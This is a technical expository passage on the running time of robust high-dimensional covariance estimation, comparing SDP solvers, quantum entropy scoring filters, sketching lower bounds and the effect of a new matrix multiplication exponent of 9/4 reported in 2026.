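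The numerator of each score is the squared length of exp(Ψ/2)(Zᵢ − ν). Computing all N of these vectors would be far too slow, but the algorithm needs only their lengths. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random matrix Q with about (log d)/ε² rows preserves all these lengths to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The algorithm therefore applies p(Ψ) to the rows of Q rather than to the samples. Each row of Qp(Ψ) has d² entries, and its inner products with the samples again have the form yᵢᵀVyᵢ. Summing the squares of these inner products over the rows gives the N numerators. The sum of the squared entries of Qp(Ψ) gives the trace in the denominator.

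Leaving out logarithms, one multiplication by Ψ costs d^3.26/ε², the polynomial repeats it 1/ε times, and the projection repeats that for 1/ε² rows. One set of scores thus costs d^3.26/ε⁵. The solver needs about 1/ε³ rounds, which brings the total to

d^3.26/ε⁸.

At ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε⁸ is 10¹⁶. A factor of 10⁴ comes from the number of samples and also applies to computing the empirical covariance. The remaining factor of 10¹² comes from making the estimate robust.

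### Replacing the solver with a filter

Li and Ye keep the outer rounds and both identities but replace the SDPs with a filter that Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Jerry Li is an author of both papers, and the earlier one lists covariance estimation as a direction for further work.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the current data and m their average. For a parameter α ≥ 0, the quantum entropy score of a sample Z is

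(Z − m)ᵀU(Z − m), where U = exp(αC) / tr exp(αC).

U is the matrix of trace 1 that maximises α·tr(UC) plus the entropy −tr(U log U). The first term is larger when U puts more weight on directions of large variance, and the entropy is larger when the weight is spread over many directions. At α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the average, divided by the dimension. As α tends to infinity, U concentrates on the top eigenvector of C, and the score becomes that of the older filter.

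Intermediate values of α help when outliers lie in several directions. Suppose the good data are standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and an adversary places 1% of the points along each of ten perpendicular directions, half on each side of the mean, at distance √1000, which is typical of good points too. These ten directions have variance 10.9 and the others 0.9. The distance score (α = 0) is about 1 for both good and bad points. The top-eigenvector score can detect one group and miss the other nine, so the older filter may need ten passes, and in the worst case as many as there are dimensions. With α = 1, U puts almost a tenth of its weight on each of the ten directions. Every outlier then scores about 100 and a typical good point about 1, so one pass can deal with all ten groups.

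The full algorithm of Dong and colleagues groups these passes into cycles. Within each cycle, it sums the covariance matrices from earlier passes and uses the sum in the exponent. Each pass lowers the weights of high-scoring samples until the weighted total of the scores falls to a quarter of its initial value. A cycle of O(log d) passes cuts the largest eigenvalue by a third, and O(log d) cycles bring it down to a constant. The weighted average then has error of order √ε, as the first phase of the covariance procedure requires.

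The scores can be off by 10% without harm, because they are used only to choose which samples lose weight. While the largest eigenvalue is still too big, good samples account for at most about 11% of the weighted total, even with approximate scores. Each pass therefore takes more weight from bad samples than from good ones. The final average is computed from the weights and the data, so errors in the scores do not affect it directly. The SDP solver needed more accuracy, because its total weight had to be correct to within a fraction of ε.

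If errors of 10% are allowed, a logarithmic number of projection rows is enough. The exponent also stays of order log d, so the polynomial's degree stays logarithmic. Without logarithmic factors, the powers of 1/ε then compare as follows.

| Source of the cost | SDP solver (2019) | Entropy scores (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication by the d² × d² matrix | d^3.26/ε² | d^3.26/ε² |
| Degree of the polynomial | 1/ε | 1 |
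| Rows of the projection | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Rounds of scoring | 1/ε³ | 1 |
| One mean estimate | d^3.26/ε⁸ | d^3.26/ε² |

The first phase can use the filter almost unchanged, after a pruning step that removes products very far from the rest. The second phase is harder because the sharper version of the filter, like the sharper 2018 estimator, assumes an exactly known covariance and sub-Gaussian tails. The products' covariance is not known exactly, and their tails are not sub-Gaussian.

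Li and Ye handle both problems by tracking how far the second moments of the good samples can stray from the identity. The resulting error is the same as in 2019,

√(ετ) + ε log(1/ε)

up to a constant. For sub-Gaussian data with a known covariance, it would be ε√log(1/ε).

The second phase also has to measure how far the variance exceeds 1, and this excess is so small that a 10% error in the whole variance would hide it. Li and Ye therefore estimate the difference between the weighted covariance and the identity directly, with an error proportional to the size of that difference.

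Their theorem gives the relative guarantee of 2019 from about as many samples, with probability at least 0.99, in time

Õ(T(N, d) log κ).

The only power of 1/ε is the one already in T(N, d). At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the growth rate drops from 10^25.8 to 10^13.8.

### How practical the algorithms are

Li and Ye describe the result as robustness essentially "for free", which is true of the powers of d and 1/ε but not of the logarithms. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, with every hidden constant set to 1, their bounds allow about 500 sets of scores per outer round. Each set can take about 6,000 multiplications as large as the one that computes the empirical covariance, for a total of three million per outer round. With ordinary matrix multiplication, each of these takes N·d² = 10¹⁶ steps, so four outer rounds would take as many steps as the old filter's 10²³. These are worst-case bounds, and the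 filter may stop much earlier, so only an implementation could show which method is faster at this size.

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 paper reports an implementation or an experiment. Dong and colleagues described fast packing and covering solvers in 2019 as "not yet practical". They implemented their own scores, but to detect outliers rather than to estimate a covariance. Their code handled 1,024-dimensional data without special optimisation and 8,192-dimensional data with an approximate version. For the image and word data, they first rescaled the data using the covariance of a separate clean sample, which a covariance estimator does not have. Covariance estimation would also involve the products of samples, which have a million dimensions when the samples have 1,000.

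The slower methods of 2016 have a better practical record. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) refined them and tested them on synthetic and real data. On a well-known genetic dataset with corrupted entries, the robust covariance estimators beat all earlier approaches and nearly matched the result on clean data.

The faster algorithms may be limited more by the amount of data than by computing time. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, d²/ε² is 10¹⁰ samples before constants, or 80 terabytes in double precision. With only a million samples, the relative error would be around 1 even if none were corrupted. At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the same formula gives a million samples, which would fit in a laptop's memory, but ε = 0.1 may well be above the unspecified limit on ε in both theorems.

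## What limits the running time, and what a weaker goal saves

Li and Ye's algorithm runs in time T(N, d) log κ, up to logarithmic factors, so a substantially faster robust algorithm would have to avoid the matrix multiplication that produces the empirical covariance. Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shortcut in 2019 and found evidence against one: an observation about clean data, a theorem about one class of methods, and a reduction from a problem they conjecture to be hard. Throughout, ε and κ are constants, N is about d², no eigenvalue of Σ exceeds 1, and only the growth with d matters.

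### Clean data are no easier

Clean data are a special case of corrupted data, because the adversary may put back exactly the points it removed. On clean data, a robust algorithm's output and the empirical covariance are both within constant Frobenius distance of Σ, so they are within constant distance of each other. A robust algorithm faster than T(N, d) would therefore approximate the product XXᵀ/N faster than any method known in 2019.

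This is only evidence from absence, but one obvious shortcut, using fewer samples, fails. With n samples the error is about d/√n, so using a tenth of the data makes it about three times larger. Saving a power of d in running time this way multiplies the error by a power of d.

### Compressing the samples first

Another shortcut, oblivious sketching, mixes the samples together instead of dropping some of them. Let A be the N × d matrix whose rows are the samples divided by √N, so that the empirical covariance is AᵀA. The method draws a random t × N matrix S, with t much smaller than N, and uses (SA)ᵀ(SA) as the estimate. For some structured families of S, computing SA is very fast, and multiplying (SA)ᵀ by SA then involves t rows instead of N. The sketching is called oblivious because S does not depend on the data.

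The standard guarantee is a squared error of order ‖A‖_F⁴/t. Since ‖A‖_F² is about d, this is about d²/t, so constant error requires t to be about d², the number of samples we started with.

Cheng and colleagues proved that for N = d², any oblivious sketch with this accuracy needs at least order d²/log d rows, so a better choice of S would not help much. Their proof turns a sketch into a protocol between Alice and Bob. The entries of A are random ±1/d, and Alice holds the left half of the columns while Bob holds the right half. The inner product of one of her columns with one of his is an entry of AᵀA, typically of size 1/d. From its sign, they can tell whether the two columns agree in more than half of their places.

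Alice and Bob draw S from shared randomness, which requires no communication. Alice multiplies her half by S and sends Bob the result, about td/2 numbers of order log d bits each. Bob does the same with his half and can now approximate every entry of AᵀA. If the sketch is accurate, most of the signs are correct.

Deciding the sign for a single pair of random columns is the Gap-Hamming problem, which takes order N bits of communication. Alice does not know which of her d/2 columns Bob will ask about, so her one message must work for all of them, which takes order dN = d³ bits. Her message has only order td log d bits, so t must be at least order d²/log d.

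The printed proof inverts a constant. It needs a squared error below 1/(4·10⁸), but the lemma allows 4·10⁸. The result still holds if we set all but N/K rows of A to zero and rescale the rest to preserve the norm. The inner products then grow by a factor of √K, so they exceed any constant error when the constant K is large enough, and the bound on t falls only by a factor of K.

A more serious gap is that the lemma concerns AᵀA, while the statistical problem is to estimate the true covariance. The random signs have the identity as their true covariance, so an estimator could simply return the identity. The lemma shows that a small sketch cannot reproduce the sampling noise in AᵀA, but covariance estimation doesn't require that noise. For Gaussian data, a short argument closes the gap. Let X be the matrix with the samples as its rows. If S has t orthonormal rows, the rows of SX are t independent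 samples from the same Gaussian. An invertible change of rows brings any other S of rank t into this form without losing information. A sketch with t rows therefore carries exactly as much information as t samples, and constant Frobenius error requires order d² samples.

Neither argument applies to a matrix S chosen after looking at the data, or to methods that never form a sketch, such as fast matrix multiplication. The simplest data-dependent choice of S, which favours long samples, gains little here because Gaussian samples all have nearly the same length.

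### Returning weights instead of a matrix

An algorithm could avoid both obstacles by returning one weight per sample instead of a d × d matrix. The weighted average of XXᵀ would be close to Σ, and anyone who needed the matrix could compute that average. On clean data, equal weights suffice and require no computation. According to Cheng and colleagues, every efficient robust estimator known in 2019 finds such weights.

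With outliers the weights carry information, and the paper shows how much. The good samples in its hard instance are standard Gaussian. Take a subspace of dimension d/2, which the algorithm is allowed to know, and let P be the projection onto it. The bad samples are Gaussian with covariance

(I + 2δP)/(1 + δ), where δ = c/(ε√d)

and c is of order √log d. They have the same average squared length as the good samples, but slightly more of it lies inside the subspace.

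With d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and c = 3, squared lengths average 10,000 for both good and bad samples and typically vary by about 140. Inside the subspace, a good sample has squared length 5,000, give or take 100, while a bad one has about 6,150. The bad samples shift the empirical covariance by 2.3 in Frobenius norm, compared with sampling noise of about 1. As d grows, c also grows, and the shift eventually exceeds any constant.

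Good weights must therefore put little total weight on the bad samples, and Cheng and colleagues show that it is at most ε/4, a quarter of those samples' share of the data. At least half of the bad samples then have weight at most 1/(2N). Few good samples can have so little weight, because the weights sum to 1 and none can exceed 1/((1 − ε)N). So at most 2εN samples have weight up to 1/(2N), and they include at least half of the bad ones. Anyone who has the weights can list these samples in N more steps.

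The direct way to find them without weights is to compute xᵀPx for every sample. This is the reverse operation from the solver, with V = P, and for a general P it costs as much as the empirical covariance. A random projection onto k dimensions measures lengths with a relative error of about 1/√k. The gap to detect is of relative size 1/√d, up to logarithms, so k has to be nearly as large as d and nothing is saved. (The paper prints d² rows at this point, apparently a slip for d.)

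Cheng and colleagues conjecture that no method for this problem is faster than rectangular matrix multiplication. The conjecture has to be about arbitrary subspaces, because if coordinate axes span the subspace, adding up half of the squared coordinates solves the problem in the time it takes to read the data. A real estimator has a harder task than the conjecture describes, since it is not given the subspace to examine.

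### The exponent after October 2026

All this evidence compares robust estimation with matrix multiplication, so it doesn't establish how fast the multiplication can be. The best known exponent for multiplying a d × d² matrix by a d² × d matrix, the product needed here, was about 3.25 until the autumn of 2026. On 2 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent for square matrices, is at most 9/4, down from the previous year's record of 2.371.

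On its own, the square bound would not have helped covariance estimation, since it gives only ω + 1 = 3.25 for this shape, no better than before. The improvement came a week later from Uznański, whose note, by its own account the work of OpenAI's Codex throughout, extends the argument to rectangles. For k ≥ 1/2 it gives

ω(1, k, 1) ≤ 1 + k + 1/(4k).

When k is at least 1, reading the input alone gives an exponent of 1 + k. The bound exceeds this by 1/4 for square matrices and by 1/8 at k = 2, where it is 3.125.

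These proofs start from polynomials, which are cheap to multiply. The product of two polynomials with a and b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients, and that many multiplications suffice to find it. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned OpenAI's proof, which did not construct an algorithm, into an explicit one. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, …, P_{c+1} using only c multiplications. We compute A(P_j − zP_{j+1}) for j = 1, …, c, multiply the j-th result by z^(j−1), and add everything up. All the terms cancel except

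AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one after another. With some care, we can also fit part of one more product into the gap between the two terms. In total, c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them partial.

The price is that the polynomials being multiplied are slightly longer. Pass repeats the step in many variables, weighs the saving against the extra length, and converts the result into a matrix multiplication algorithm with any exponent above

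(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI stated its theorem for complex numbers, but covariance data are real. The exponent is the same for real numbers because each complex operation takes only a few real ones. Uznański's bound holds over every field of characteristic zero, which includes the reals, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved it over every field in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026). Filmus recovered the rectangular bounds by another method, according to *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026).

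The robust algorithms use matrix multiplication as a subroutine, so we can substitute the new exponent without changing anything else. Their remaining steps on d × d matrices take d^2.25 time, which does not affect the overall bound. Up to logarithmic factors in d and 1/ε, Li and Ye's running time becomes d^3.125 log κ/ε², and the 2019 algorithm's becomes d^3.125 log κ/ε⁸.

The new algorithm makes no difference in practice. At d = 1,000 it lowers the growth rate by a factor of about 2.4, and Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The method also seems to have reached its limit, since Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of its ingredients, under the rules they specify, gives a better exponent for any shape.

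### A lower bound for exact multiplication

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, which rules out ω = 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which is by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, but a separate theorem shows that these networks cannot become that small.

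The value of the exponent has a formal proof in the Lean proof assistant. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt that proof and ran it through two separate checkers. The manuscript also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices, for every n. For n = 1,000 the bound is 2.8 million, while the schoolbook method uses a billion multiplications.

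Maier reports that the formal proof also contains exact results for rectangular shapes, and describes their effect on products with one short dimension. The covariance product has one long dimension, and for that shape the square theorem alone gives nothing new. Suppose multiplying an n × n² matrix by an n² × n matrix takes n^x operations. The same exponent applies to n² × n times n × n, and to n × n times n × n². Nesting the three products as blocks within blocks multiplies two square matrices of side n·n·n² = n⁴ in n^(3x) operations. A square product of that size takes (n⁴)^(9/4) = n⁹, so x is at least 3, which already follows from the size of the input. The square theorem is therefore consistent with any exponent from 3 to 3.125 for the covariance shape.

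A proof that the exponent is exactly 3.125 would settle the cost of computing the exact empirical covariance, but not the cost of estimating Σ. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose is as hard as general multiplication, because if we stack A on top of Bᵀ, the product AB appears as one block of the result. But the lower bound applies to computations that use only arithmetic operations and give the exact product for every input. An estimator only has to be approximately right on most random inputs. It may also round numbers, compare them and branch, and if it returns weights, it does not compute the product at all.

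Approximation can already save a lot of time when the tolerance is loose. With d^1.5 samples, the Frobenius error is about d^(1/4), and by Uznański's bound the multiplication takes only d^2.67 time, less than the d³ needed to read d² samples. Nobody has found a comparable saving at constant error.

### Fewer samples for a weaker guarantee

The estimate from d^1.5 samples has a large Frobenius error because small errors in its d² entries add up, but it is accurate to within about d^(−1/4) in any single direction. Estimating the variance in each direction to within a constant factor requires only about d clean samples and one multiplication of square matrices, which takes d^2.25 time.

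With outliers, the statistical query barrier of nearly d² samples applies even to this goal unless ε is well below 1/√d. In that range, the estimator of Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi works.

Comparing pairs of samples suggests why the threshold lies there. Suppose the data are rescaled so that Σ = I. To add a constant amount to the variance in a direction v, an adversary must place a fraction ε of the points at distance about 1/√ε along v. The inner product of two such points is about 1/ε in size, while that of two good samples is typically about √d. At d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, these sizes are about 100 and 32, so pairs of planted points stand out. At ε = 10%, they are about 10 and 32, and an algorithm has to combine evidence from many samples to detect the planted points.

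The new value of ω also lowers this estimator's running time, (N + d)^(ω + 1/2), to d^2.75 when there are about d samples. The table lists exponents of d at constant ε, except in the last row, where ε must be small.

| Method | Error it controls | Before October 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension halving (Lai and colleagues) | additive | 4.74 | 4.5 |
| Refinement (Cheng and colleagues; Li and Ye) | relative Frobenius | 3.25 | 3.125 |
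| Rare corruption (Duchi and colleagues) | constant factor in each direction | 2.87 | 2.75 |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the running times in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 13 at d = 1,000. The sample sizes differ much more, at roughly a thousand against a million. But the algorithm in the last row is slower than the corresponding computation on clean data by a factor of √d, whereas Li and Ye's is slower only by logarithmic factors.

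For corruption between these extremes, Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, gave polynomial-time estimators that need fewer samples when they have to tolerate a smaller fraction of outliers. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds for statistical query algorithms. A rough calculation with fourth moments suggests how many samples are needed. Planted points that change the variance along v by a constant raise the fourth moment there by about 1/ε. The noise in the d² × d² matrix of fourth moments from n samples is about d/√n, so the change becomes visible once n exceeds about ε²d². This gives d samples at ε = 1/√d and d² at constant ε, which matches both extremes. At d = 1,000 and ε = 10%, it gives 10,000 samples instead of a million. The estimators save data but not computing time, because they rely on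 sum-of-squares relaxations, which also make Novikov's algorithm slow.

Linear regression offers a similar trade, because the covariance of the inputs is often needed only to estimate the regression coefficients. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2019), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, estimated these coefficients with error of order σε log(1/ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the response. When the covariance of the inputs is unknown, their method uses about d²/ε² additional unlabelled samples. A polynomial-time statistical query algorithm that uses only d^(2−c) samples, for some fixed c > 0, cannot get below order σ√ε. With constants set to 1 and ε = 0.01, the error is 0.1σ instead of 0.046σ, which may be acceptable when d² samples are not available.
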